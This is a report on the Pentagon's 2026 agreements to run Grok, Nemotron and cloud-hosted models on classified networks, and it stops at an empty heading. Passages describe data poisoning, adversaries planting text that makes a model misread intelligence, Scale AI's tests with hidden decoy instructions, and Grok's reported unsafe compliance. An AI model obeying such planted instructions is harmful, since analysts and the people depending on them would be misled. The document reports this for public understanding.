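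Fields quotes Stanley listing other uses, including planning operations, writing and combining reports, predicting supply needs, managing personnel and tracking medical supplies. Much of this is the sort of paperwork Lauren Kahn had expected AI to help with, but Stanley also mentioned using Grok to analyze where an adversary's forces might be.

Michael's remark in September about Grok's speed in Maven is weak evidence of how good the model is. Vincent reports that in the same conversation, Michael said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and that each model had different strengths depending on the mission. Speed also depends on the size of the model and the number of chips running it, and a quick answer about forty intelligence reports can still miss the contradiction an analyst was looking for.

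### Starshield and the satellite question

The name "Starshield AI" is confusing because Starshield was originally a satellite business. SpaceX's *Supporting National Security*, a page online in 2024, describes three services for governments: satellites that observe the Earth, secure communications, and satellite bodies that carry a customer's equipment.

In the June 2026 filing, SpaceX still defined Starshield as a secure satellite network for government customers, and it called the service that gives governments access to Grok "xAI Gov". By August 31 the Pentagon was calling the government version of Grok a Starshield AI product. SpaceX had probably renamed its government AI business over the summer, using a brand that its military customers already knew.

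News reports then used the new name for older events. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) says the launch came more than a year after the Pentagon signed a contract with Starshield AI. When the Pentagon announced that contract in July 2025, it named xAI. The same article calls Musk the founder of "SpaceXAI", another name for the AI business.

Some writers assumed from the name SpaceX that satellites were involved. Basenor's *Pentagon Deploys xAI's Grok for Government to 1.7M Users* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, describes Grok as reaching the Pentagon through Starshield, which it calls the military branch of Starlink. Some secondary accounts of the May 1 agreements also list satellite communications among what SpaceX supplies.

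The available documents don't support the idea that SpaceX's agreement covers satellites. The Pentagon's August release describes software and doesn't mention satellites. Its May release gives SpaceX the same role as the other companies. In June, SpaceX also defined its satellite network and the government version of Grok separately. The unpublished agreement may have a clause about satellites, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

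A satellite could still carry some of the traffic. For example, a question to Grok from an officer on a ship could travel by Starshield satellite to a data center on land. The satellite would be the network link, as a cable would be for an analyst in Washington. The Pentagon could buy that link under a separate contract, and it would work equally well for a question to Gemini. SpaceX plans to put AI computing into orbit, but it expects to begin deploying those satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so they can't be part of what it supplied in 2026.

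SpaceX's other government work doesn't depend on the May agreement, and is much larger and older than its AI business. It launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's national security launch program in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). It also flew all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station that year, and it helps the federal disaster agency after hurricanes and wildfires.

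The May agreement is also separate from a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of drones that follow spoken commands. SpaceX and xAI had both entered the contest by February, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The contest and the agreement both involve AI, but the contest is to build a weapons technology, while the agreement is to put existing AI on classified networks.

### Objections to Grok in classified work

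Officials had objected to Grok well before the Pentagon agreed to use it on classified networks. Most of what is known comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Wall Street Journal. They said the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. The classified review discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

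The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. According to the Journal, the office's concerns included weak safeguards and the difficulty of tracing what data xAI had trained the model on. Officials also thought xAI hadn't done enough red teaming, the standard practice of attacking one's own model to find weaknesses.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that later tests showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated material in the data a model relies on. Isolating a classified network doesn't remove this risk. If the material was in the training data, it has already affected the weights that the Pentagon copies onto its network.

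Staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for the whole federal government, were also concerned about Grok. They wrote that without added safeguards it showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance", meaning that it went along with requests it should have refused. GSA officials were told to add xAI's logo to the agency's site where federal employees can try different models, but in late February the site still didn't offer Grok.

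The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government standards. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the Journal contacted him, he pointed to a post praising his team and didn't confirm or deny that account.

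Some objections came from outside the executive branch. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes a letter from more than 30 groups urging the government to bar Grok. JNS reported that six Democratic senators, led by Jon Ossoff, wrote to Hegseth about Grok's record of promoting Holocaust denial and generating sexual deepfakes of children. Warren (2026) asked in a March 15 letter whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing and what would stop the model from leaking military secrets.

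As an example of a leak, Warren cited the hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that appeared in Google's search results in 2025. Those came from the public chatbot, and Google can't index conversations on a network with no connection to the internet. Her question about testing is harder to dismiss, because a model that helps choose targets can do serious harm by being wrong.

The published replies mostly didn't address these points. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. The GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the agency evaluated all frontier models rigorously and had followed its procedures with Grok. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Journal. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, says xAI replied that it had a separate platform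 for government and was working on safety fixes.

A separate government version could answer some of the criticism, since xAI can add safeguards that the public version lacks. The Grok that the military used in 2026 was also presumably a much newer model than the one the NSA reviewed. But neither fact shows that xAI fixed the problems. Stanley's June statement was about how useful Grok was to the military, and the passages the Justice Department quoted don't deal with data poisoning or the NSA's findings.

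The Journal reported that U.S. officials critical of Grok still concluded that it was good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in war games. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on its AI strategy, said in February that he didn't consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across everything the military needs. His comparison predates the versions that Maven users were praising in September.

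## NVIDIA: open models rather than chips

A source familiar with NVIDIA's agreement with the Pentagon told the Miami Herald that it involves the company's Nemotron models, which developers use to build AI agents, and not its chips. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, which run large AI models.

If that is right, NVIDIA, like SpaceX, is in the May 1 agreements as a model maker, and it falls among the open-source suppliers in Emil Michael's rough division. The account comes from one unnamed person, and NVIDIA didn't immediately comment when Bloomberg asked. But TechSpot also described the agreement as centering on Nemotron, and in October Palantir's Shyam Sankar named Nemotron among the models the Pentagon was using.

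The agreement may still cover more than models. Bloomberg's account of the terms, carried by Advisor Perspectives, refers to NVIDIA's "models, weights, or other capabilities". "Other capabilities" could include the software for running models, which NVIDIA also sells.

### What Nemotron is

Nemotron is a family of open models. Besides the weights, NVIDIA publishes much of the training data and a description of the training methods.

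The Nemotron family has grown since the agreement. Nemotron 3 was the current generation on May 1. A month later NVIDIA (2026) announced the largest model of that generation, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Nemotron 3.5 followed, with a small model, Lightning, in August and a larger one, Super VL, in October. Super VL has 120 billion parameters and can also interpret images, documents and video. On December 1 NVIDIA promised the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027.

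These models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which much of the model is split into small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Super VL uses about 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token, so it needs far less computation than if it used all of them. NVIDIA (2026) reports speeds of more than 600 tokens per second on agent tasks.

Speed matters for agents because one task can require many calls to the model. NVIDIA describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that gives the model memory, tools and security controls. Suppose the analyst with forty reports on ship movements used an agent instead of a chat window. The harness would send the model her question and a list of tools, such as a search of the report archive and a distance calculator. The model would request a tool, and the harness would run it and add the result to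 the text. The model would then process the longer text and choose the next step. After a few dozen rounds, the agent might report that one ship couldn't have traveled between two reported positions in the time available.

The Pentagon calls all eight suppliers "frontier" AI companies, a description that fits NVIDIA only loosely. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Lightning solved about 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That is a modest score for a model released in August 2026, though Lightning is also small and cheap to run.

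A small model can be good enough for a narrow job. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes how the company further trained a small open model on intelligence writing for a Pentagon customer. Scale AI reports that the resulting model outperformed systems built on frontier models at less than 1% of the cost and runs offline on portable devices. The company sells this kind of training, so it has a reason to present the result favorably. It didn't name the open model, which may not have been Nemotron.

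### Open weights on a closed network

Most people use AI as a hosted service. Their requests travel over the internet to the maker's servers, which send back answers. The maker keeps the model's weights and can filter requests, replace the model or close a customer's account.

A classified network has no connection to those servers, so the maker of a closed model such as Grok has to allow the model's weights onto isolated machines, under terms it negotiates with the Pentagon. Nemotron's weights are on public websites, so a Pentagon engineer can download them, scan them for malicious code and carry them into the classified network on an approved storage device. At four bits per parameter, Super VL's weights take up roughly 60 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

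The engineer then needs software to run the model. NVIDIA sells this in packages called NIM microservices. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the speech versions, each package contains a model, the software that runs it on the chips and an interface for other programs. The analyst's application sends her question to that interface and receives the answer without any text leaving the network.

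NVIDIA isn't needed once the model is installed. It can't read users' questions, repair a fault remotely or switch the model off. The agency has to maintain the model itself or pay another company to do so.

The agency also has to provide its own safeguards. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst who asks a model to summarize public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. Scale AI says the model should answer the first request and decline the second "with no external filter to fall back on". That slightly overstates the problem, because an agency can install a filter on its own network, and NVIDIA publishes safety models that could serve as one. But the agency has to choose, install and maintain the filters itself, while on a hosted service the model's maker usually runs them.

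### The reported terms

Most of what is known about the terms comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source, whom it describes as familiar with the agreement. NVIDIA agreed not to impose any usage policy or model license that would restrict the Pentagon beyond what US law and constitutional authority require. It also promised the Pentagon "full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions, including developing autonomous weapons systems. The plural "their" in an agreement with one company suggests that the Pentagon may have used the same text for several companies.

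Bloomberg wrote that this gave the Pentagon far greater license than earlier AI deals. But TechSpot reported that several of the companies had said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

"Development" is ambiguous. Engineers could use Nemotron to write software for a drone or simulate its flights, and the finished drone might contain no language model. They could also build a Nemotron model into the weapon. The broad promise about the department's missions seems to allow both, within the law. The Associated Press's source didn't say which company's agreement mentions human oversight, so NVIDIA's may or may not have such a clause.

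In return, the Pentagon commits only to using NVIDIA's technology in a way that is consistent with Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights. The Miami Herald's source described the same language, but the same person may have spoken to both news organizations. Bloomberg noted that the commitment "stops short of any clearly stipulated monitoring and evaluation mechanisms". The Constitution already binds the Pentagon, so the clause adds little unless somebody checks compliance, and NVIDIA can't observe a model running on a classified network.

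These terms sound like a large concession, but the public already gets similar ones. NVIDIA has released Nemotron models under increasingly permissive licenses:

- The general license for its open models, last modified in October 2025, has the most conditions. In it, NVIDIA (2025) ends a user's rights automatically if the user disables a safety guardrail without substituting a similar one. Users must also follow the company's ethics terms.
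- The Nemotron license of December 2025 has neither condition. NVIDIA (2025) grants users an irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the models, which they lose if they sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over them. Users must still obey export and sanctions laws. NVIDIA published an almost identical license for its open models generally in April 2026.
- OpenMDW-1.1 is a license from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on May 28, four weeks after the Pentagon agreement, that NVIDIA would use it for future Nemotron releases.

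OpenMDW-1.1 is about a page long and gives users permission "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction". In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submits the license to the body that certifies open-source licenses and affirms that it doesn't discriminate against any field of use, which includes weapons. Nothing links NVIDIA's choice of license to the Pentagon, and the company also adopted the license for its robotics and quantum computing models.

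Anyone who downloads Lightning today can therefore do almost everything that the Pentagon's agreement reportedly allows. The waiver matters more for other products, such as the older Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA's software catalog lists under the general license from October 2025. Without a waiver, an agency that trained Nano to stop refusing requests, without adding a similar safeguard, would lose its right to use the model. The Pentagon might well want to do this, since it had sought models from OpenAI that would seldom refuse.

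The ethics terms would have restricted the Pentagon much less. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) encourages users to reduce bias and prohibits uses that break the law, such as illegal surveillance. A customer that has already promised to act lawfully gives up little by accepting that prohibition. The same terms apply to NVIDIA's paid software, which has a separate license (NVIDIA, 2026), so the agreement may also have been a way to settle the terms for the tools that run Nemotron.

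The agreement could also protect the Pentagon if NVIDIA adopted a stricter license for a later model. A larger question, which also concerns the other suppliers, is who can limit military use once a company has waived its own rules.

### Jensen Huang's argument for open models

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security group, that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," according to TechSpot.

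Huang made the case for open models more fully in July 2026, when officials in Washington were debating how to respond to a powerful open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he and other technology leaders warned that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few companies that sell closed ones. Dille's *Jensen Huang calls for stronger government partnership in surprise conference appearance* (2026) reports that he defended open models again in December at a conference in Washington, where he also urged the industry to put national security first.

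The security argument depends on outside review. NVIDIA writes in *Open Models, Closed Environments*, a blog post about Palantir, that independent researchers can find vulnerabilities, biases and unintended behavior that a single organization may miss. Reviewers can't find a hidden flaw just by reading billions of weights, so they mostly have to test how the model behaves. But they can run as many tests as they like, retrain the model and see what changes.

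Publishing the training data also helps the Pentagon know what to test for. Officials who reviewed Grok had trouble tracing what xAI had trained it on. For Lightning, NVIDIA lists the sources, although it marks some details as unknown or undisclosed. The list shows that Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, generated hundreds of billions of tokens of the training text. NVIDIA also discloses that some of the models it used to generate text occasionally produced answers that promoted nationalistic narratives or sided with particular political entities. It removed those answers with keyword filters, which can miss the same ideas expressed in other words.

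The objection most relevant to classified use is that an adversary can download the same model. A foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for a passage of text that makes Nemotron ignore a report or misread a ship's position, then plant that passage in a document it expects American analysts to collect. Isolating the network wouldn't help, because the analysts would bring the document in themselves. With a closed model, the attacker would have to either experiment on a public version, where the maker might notice, or guess how a government version behaves.

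Scale AI's tests suggest this is a realistic concern. The company hid decoy instructions in material such as emails and support tickets, and another Nemotron 3.5 model, Bolt, initially resisted 47% of them. The decoys were meant to waste computing power, not to deceive anyone, but a model that follows one kind of hidden instruction may well follow another.

After further training, the figure rose to 93%. That partly supports Huang, since an outside company found a weakness in the model and greatly reduced it. If an agency retrains its copy in secret, attackers also won't have an exact duplicate, though an attack that works on the public version may still work on the modified one. But Scale AI needed little computing power for each round of training, and someone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards could probably do so with little as well.

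The openness of these models helps the Pentagon only if someone tests and retrains them. If an agency installs the public version unchanged, adversaries can practice attacks on an identical copy.

Everyone in the dispute has money at stake. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang said open models could increase demand for chips and data centers. NVIDIA has also invested in Reflection, the other supplier of open models on the Pentagon's list. On the other side, *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money from closed models, were lobbying for tighter controls.

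### Palantir's engine for government agencies

On June 29, 2026, Palantir announced what it called an "intelligent engine" for running Nemotron at government agencies and companies that operate critical infrastructure. The announcement is the most detailed public account of how an agency might use the models on a classified network.

Palantir first installs a Nemotron model on the agency's machines, which can be air-gapped (cut off from all unsecured networks). Its engineers then adjust the instructions and data that the model receives for each kind of task. As people work, the engine records what they and the model do at each step. It then trains the model further on these records, which changes the model's weights.

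The analyst's agent might keep reporting contradictions that turn out to be differences between time zones. She would reject them, and the engine would store each rejection. After enough rejections, a new round of training should produce a model that checks the time zone first.

NVIDIA says that agencies own the retrained models, "including the weights that encode their operational knowledge". These weights could reveal some of that knowledge to anyone who obtained them, so an agency that trained a model on secret reports would probably have to treat the new weights as secret too. The public would have only the original Nemotron. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, presented owning the weights as an advantage over using closed models, whose makers might absorb a customer's knowledge into their own weights.

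If analysts accept wrong answers, the engine may train the model to give more of them, a risk the announcement doesn't discuss. In a Scale AI test, Lightning pointed out that a fact was missing instead of guessing 86% of the time when it reasoned step by step before answering, but only 37% of the time when it answered directly. A busy analyst who chose the faster setting could easily approve some of the guesses.

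The announcement is weak evidence of military use. Karp said many of Palantir's US clients were already using Nemotron models, but he didn't name any. NVIDIA's examples were mostly civilian, such as food safety and highway maintenance. Neither company mentioned the May 1 agreement. Palantir didn't need that agreement, because the public license already let it install and modify the models. Sankar's remark in October is better evidence that the Pentagon was using Nemotron.

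### How the chips arrive

Palantir's engine runs on NVIDIA hardware, so NVIDIA's chips reach classified data centers even though they aren't part of the May agreement. In March, Palantir presented the engine's underlying design as especially useful for customers that already owned NVIDIA chips.

Much of NVIDIA's hardware reaches the government through other companies. A cloud company that builds a classified region can buy NVIDIA's chips and rent the computing power to the Pentagon. An agency that prefers to own its machines can buy complete servers from a manufacturer. NVIDIA has published a standard design for these installations, called AI Factory for Government. According to NVIDIA, the server makers Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will offer systems based on it, and the cloud providers CoreWeave and Oracle support it for their government customers.

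NVIDIA also works with agencies directly. NVIDIA (2025) announced in October that it was building AI infrastructure with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which do nuclear weapons research. That work began before the Pentagon's agreement and doesn't depend on it.

NVIDIA's chips can also run other companies' models, such as Grok or ChatGPT, so an analyst may rely on the chips every day without using an NVIDIA model. NVIDIA optimizes Nemotron for its own hardware, which gives customers a reason to choose its chips. Articles that describe NVIDIA as the chip supplier in the May 1 agreements may be right that its chips are in the data center, but the purchase was probably part of a contract with a cloud company or a server maker.

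## Microsoft, AWS and Oracle: cloud hosting

Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were running classified clouds for the US government years before the May 1 agreements, and Microsoft and AWS already offered large language models in theirs. Emil Michael called Microsoft and AWS "infrastructure companies", according to Breaking Defense, and also praised Oracle's infrastructure. On classified networks, all three mainly act as hosts, usually for models that another company trained.

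### How a host runs a model without the internet

Each cloud region consists of several data centers. AWS groups them into "availability zones", which are in separate buildings and have their own backup power and networking. If a customer stores its data in two zones of one region, the system writes every change to both at once. A copy in a different region lags slightly behind. AWS's two regions for top secret data are more than 1,000 miles apart, so a storm that shut down one would be unlikely to affect the other.

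A classified region has no internet connection. According to Oracle's data sheet for its Isolated Region, a product for governments worldwide, encryption devices link the region to the customer's classified networks, and only authorized staff on site can operate it. Oracle's engineers elsewhere can't see the data and don't know what the customer is running. Engineers with US government clearances operate the company's American top secret regions from secure operations centers, an arrangement Oracle announced in 2023 along with its top secret approval.

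Isolation makes maintenance slower. Oracle prepares a package of updates outside the isolated region. The package can enter through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that inspects data moving between networks of different classification. It can also go "out-of-band", by a separate route such as a disk that a cleared employee carries into the building. Operations staff inside then install it. New model weights most likely arrive in much the same way.

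Once the weights are in the region, the host can offer the model through a managed service. AWS has Bedrock, and Microsoft has the Azure OpenAI Service, whose models it now offers through a larger product, Foundry. The host loads the model onto its chips, keeps it running and gives programmers an API, an interface their software can send requests to. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains that customers don't have to manage any servers and that they reach every model through the same API. A programmer can switch models with small changes to the code. A careful team would still test the new model first, because different models can give quite different answers to the same instructions.

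An API lets an agency build a model into its own software. An official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil didn't offer one in September 2026. The same official claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems.

Managed services also include embedding models, which convert passages of text into long lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose the analyst with forty reports on ship movements had forty thousand, far too many to fit into one request. An embedding model can convert every passage in the archive. When she asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and sends only those to the language model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, saves a lot of computing, but the search may fail to send the language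 model the one report that contradicts the others.

An agency can also rent the chips and install a model itself. In Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, for example, customers can use Azure Machine Learning to run open models or build their own, according to the company's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). An open model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron could therefore run on a host's machines even if the host's catalog doesn't include it.

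In either arrangement, the model's maker learns very little. Microsoft says prompts and answers stay inside the Top Secret cloud and that OpenAI can't access them. AWS says Bedrock keeps no record of customers' queries and doesn't share them with model makers.

The government approves these services one by one, so a region can hold classified data for years before anyone may use a language model there. The Pentagon's secret data requires IL6 approval. For top secret work, the hosts cite Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), the intelligence agencies' rules for approving computer systems. These approvals are much better documented than the Pentagon's public material on IL7.

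### The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability

Microsoft, AWS and Oracle could already sell cloud services to the Pentagon before the May agreements. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded them and Google the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract for cloud services "across all security domains and classification levels", according to the announcement quoted by Breaking Defense. Copp and O'Brien (2022) described the new cloud as a way for military personnel to access unclassified, secret and top secret data.

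The Pentagon first tried to use a single supplier. It awarded Microsoft the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion, but canceled it after a long legal battle with Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. Michael later made a similar argument for using several AI models, telling Vincent that any single model might fall behind its competitors.

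The four companies share JWCC's $9 billion ceiling, according to Bloomberg Government, though CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract* could give the impression that each has its own $9 billion. The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000 and committed no other money at the time of the award. It pays through individual orders.

The JWCC contract had a three-year base period, which would have ended around December 2025, and two option years. If the Pentagon took up the first option, any of its offices could have ordered classified computing power through the contract in May 2026.

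The hosts' May agreements therefore probably covered the terms for using AI rather than access to data centers. Bloomberg's story, carried by Advisor Perspectives, supports this reading by describing the Pentagon as pressing AI companies to accept "expanded usage terms for their models and infrastructure" on secret and top secret networks. Cloud companies have their own usage rules, separate from the model makers' rules, so the Pentagon had a reason to seek terms from both.

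### Microsoft

Microsoft runs the Azure Government cloud for unclassified work and two isolated clouds, one for secret data and one for top secret data. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, dates the IL4 and IL5 approvals of Microsoft's OpenAI service to September 2024 and its top secret approval to early 2025. DISA approved the service for IL6 in February 2025, after which government customers could use it with data at any classification level.

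The models at that stage included GPT-4o. In December 2025 Microsoft added NVIDIA's H200 chips to both classified clouds, according to its *Azure Government* blog. These chips reached classified networks through a cloud company five months before NVIDIA's own agreement. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, followed six weeks later. Microsoft sped up the release because customers across the government had asked for faster access, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026).

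Microsoft also made "confidential computing" available at every classification level in March 2026. This uses processor features to protect a program's data while the program runs, so that even someone with inside access to the machines would find the data hard to read.

Fortune reported that Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings until early 2026. That is wrong, because OpenAI's models had IL6 approval on Azure a year earlier. Fortune may have meant that Claude was the only advanced model the Pentagon was using on classified networks, or the only one that a maker had supplied under its own Pentagon deal.

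The other statement came from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Bloomberg on May 1 that the company's tools were not yet deployed on classified defense networks, although Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 for its secret and top secret clouds in January. "Available" on Azure means only that a customer can start using the model, and the first customers may have been intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon. The two companies also sell the same models separately, so OpenAI may have been talking only about the installation it was carrying out itself under the contract amendment it signed in February.

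Phillips named Palantir, which supplies Maven, as one of the first companies to adopt the OpenAI service in both of Microsoft's classified clouds. When Maven users switched to ChatGPT in 2026, the model could therefore have been running on Azure. AWS is the other obvious candidate, because OpenAI had a deal with it by then. Neither Michael nor Palantir has publicly said which company hosts the models in Maven.

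OpenAI's later models are documented only for unclassified work on Azure. On September 9, 2026, Microsoft announced three versions of GPT-5.6, along with a service for building agents, in Azure Government (*Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026)). The announcement doesn't mention the secret or top secret clouds, though Microsoft had promised in January to bring future models to them faster and to improve support for agents there. An analyst on SIPRNet may therefore still have been using an older model in September, or Microsoft may have updated the classified clouds without announcing it.

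Some of the AI on the classified clouds is Microsoft's own. Phillips lists services that translate documents, transcribe speech, classify text and detect objects in images. Many intelligence jobs need these services, which require far less computing power than a frontier model.

Microsoft did not say what it had agreed to in May, and a spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg. The best evidence of its role is therefore what was already running on Azure and Michael's remark about infrastructure companies.

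*Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed a much larger agreement later that month, worth $9.69 billion, to consolidate its Microsoft software licenses across the military services. The money is for software the services already use, not for putting AI on classified networks.

### AWS

AWS has offered classified cloud hosting the longest. It says its first top secret region, opened in 2014, was the first air-gapped commercial cloud that the government approved for classified work. It added a secret region in 2017 and later a second top secret one. In October 2025 it opened a second secret region, in the western United States, where it offers services approved under both IL6 and ICD 503 (AWS (2025)).

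The first language model AWS announced for its top secret cloud was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alongside Amazon's Titan embedding model. Bedrock became available in the Secret-East region on November 22, 2025, with a newer Claude model made for government customers, the same Titan model, and Amazon's small language model Nova Lite (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025)).

When the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to stop using Claude, it gave up the strongest model AWS had announced for either level. The only other language model in the two announcements was Nova Lite. AWS may have added others without announcing them, but it had an obvious reason to look for a replacement.

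On March 17, OpenAI said it would sell its models to defense and other government agencies through AWS, for both classified and unclassified work. Reuters reported that the AWS contract would help OpenAI carry out its February deal with the Pentagon. This put AWS in line to host a model covered by that deal before AWS had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

AWS has published much more about its unclassified government cloud, GovCloud:

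- On June 25, 2026, it announced IL4 and IL5 approval for OpenAI's GPT models, OpenAI's open models and NVIDIA's Nemotron (AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)).
- On August 24 it added two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna (AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)).
- In a longer post on the choice of models in GovCloud, AWS also lists Grok, Claude, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova.

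This catalog covers GovCloud, which goes no higher than IL5. Each model needs separate installation and approval in a classified region before the military can use it on secret networks. The catalog shows that AWS can technically run Grok and Nemotron, so AWS is a plausible host for them at higher levels. But the Pentagon doesn't necessarily use every model listed. AWS also sells GovCloud to civilian agencies and companies, and the catalog includes Claude despite the Pentagon's decision to stop using it.

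AWS says that in GovCloud no operator, including its own staff, can see a model's weights or the customer's prompts while the model is answering. If AWS offers the same protection in its classified regions, a company like xAI could host Grok there without having to trust AWS's engineers with the weights.

AWS spokesman Tim Barrett said the company had supported the military for more than a decade and looked forward to "building AI solutions that help them accomplish their critical missions". GeekWire also carried the statement. Barrett didn't describe the terms AWS and the Pentagon had negotiated late on April 30.

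"AI solutions" could refer to Amazon's own models, to Bedrock or to applications that AWS builds for a customer. Amazon expanded that last business that summer, when it announced a $1 billion program to place thousands of engineers with customers to build AI systems. The customers it named were mostly civilian, such as Southwest Airlines and the National Football League, and it didn't connect the program to the Pentagon agreement. But OpenAI's February amendment placed engineers with the military, so AWS may be supplying engineers as well as servers.

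Amazon made two other announcements at the same event that sound similar to the May agreement but don't show what AWS agreed with the Pentagon. Secret Cloud for Industry lets defense contractors run their own classified work on AWS, with the weapons maker Northrop Grumman as the first user. The second program, which comes under the intelligence agencies' existing AWS contract, offers up to $1 billion in credits to agencies that move their systems to AWS by October 2030.

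### Oracle

Oracle joined the list a few hours after the others. Of the three hosts, it gave the fullest and most direct public account of what it would supply. Its press release refers to "high-performance, cost-effective infrastructure" on which the Pentagon can run "any model". It also quotes Michael, who says the agreement provides the "secure, high-performance infrastructure" the Pentagon needs to deploy AI in its most sensitive environments.

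Oracle says it has 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, covering IL2 through IL6, top secret and special access programs. Special access programs are so sensitive that each person needs approval for the particular program as well as an ordinary clearance. The 10 regions include some for unclassified work. Potomac Officers Club's *Oracle Secures IL6 Authorization for 3 Cloud Infrastructure Regions* reported that three had approval for secret data, and Oracle may have added more since.

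Oracle's classified cloud regions are called National Security Regions. According to Oracle, Pentagon assessors approved them in 2022 for some of the Air Force's most sensitive data, and the Air Force used them for databases and for analyzing maps and networks. Approval for top secret intelligence data followed in 2023. On its military services page, Oracle calls the regions "IL6–authorized environments" for secret and top secret work. IL6 covers only secret data, so the top secret work depends on the separate approvals.

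Oracle is less specific about models than Microsoft and AWS, which have both named particular language models in their secret and top secret clouds, with dates. Oracle named none in its May release. The data sheet for its Isolated Region refers to AI features that "can include frontier GenAI models", depending on what the customer orders, but an American National Security Region may have a different catalog.

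"Any model" is best read as describing what the infrastructure could run. A region with enough chips can run almost anything, and an agency could install Nemotron there without asking anyone. But for Grok or ChatGPT, someone would still have to obtain the weights from the maker, install them and get approval. Oracle's promise that customers will avoid "vendor lock-in" also has limits, because an agency could change models easily and still find it expensive to move its databases to another company's cloud.

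Oracle also puts AI into its business software, which organizations use for tasks such as accounting and managing supplies. The release mentions this alongside the infrastructure and describes the agreement as covering "Oracle's advanced AI capabilities", so the Pentagon may also be getting some AI-assisted business software. That would fit "enterprise operations", one of the areas of work the Pentagon listed in May.

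### Oracle's July 2026 software contract

On July 23, 2026, less than three months after the AI agreement, the Pentagon announced a different kind of deal with Oracle, worth up to $6.99 billion.

Different Pentagon offices had been negotiating their own Oracle software purchases, which the Pentagon called "fragmented, one-off" buys. The Navy negotiated a single contract to replace them. According to the Department of War's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026), the contract covers "on-premises" Oracle products, which run on the customer's own machines. The Pentagon expects it to save at least $441 million over its lifetime. The Coast Guard and the intelligence agencies can also use it.

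The first five years are valued at $3.31 billion, and a five-year option would bring the total to $6.99 billion, according to Oracle (2026). Both figures are ceilings, and Stanciuc points out that the Pentagon committed none of the money at signing and will spend it only as offices place orders. Headlines such as Breaking Defense's *Oracle inks $7 billion deal to consolidate Pentagon software purchases* (2026) give the purpose correctly, but a reader could easily assume Oracle had already earned the money.

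The two deals aren't entirely separate. The Pentagon emphasizes on-premises software, while Oracle's release adds applications that customers use over a network, and Oracle executive Kim Lynch called the contract a more efficient path to "Oracle cloud and AI technology". Oracle's web page about the contract lists cloud services in the catalog, so an office might be able to order some of them through the contract.

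Even so, nothing connects the July contract to deploying AI at IL6 or IL7. Neither announcement mentions the May agreement or classified networks, and JWCC is the more natural way to buy a classified cloud. Most of the $6.99 billion pays for continued use of software that the military has been buying since the 1990s.

### Whether the agreements cover the hosts' own models

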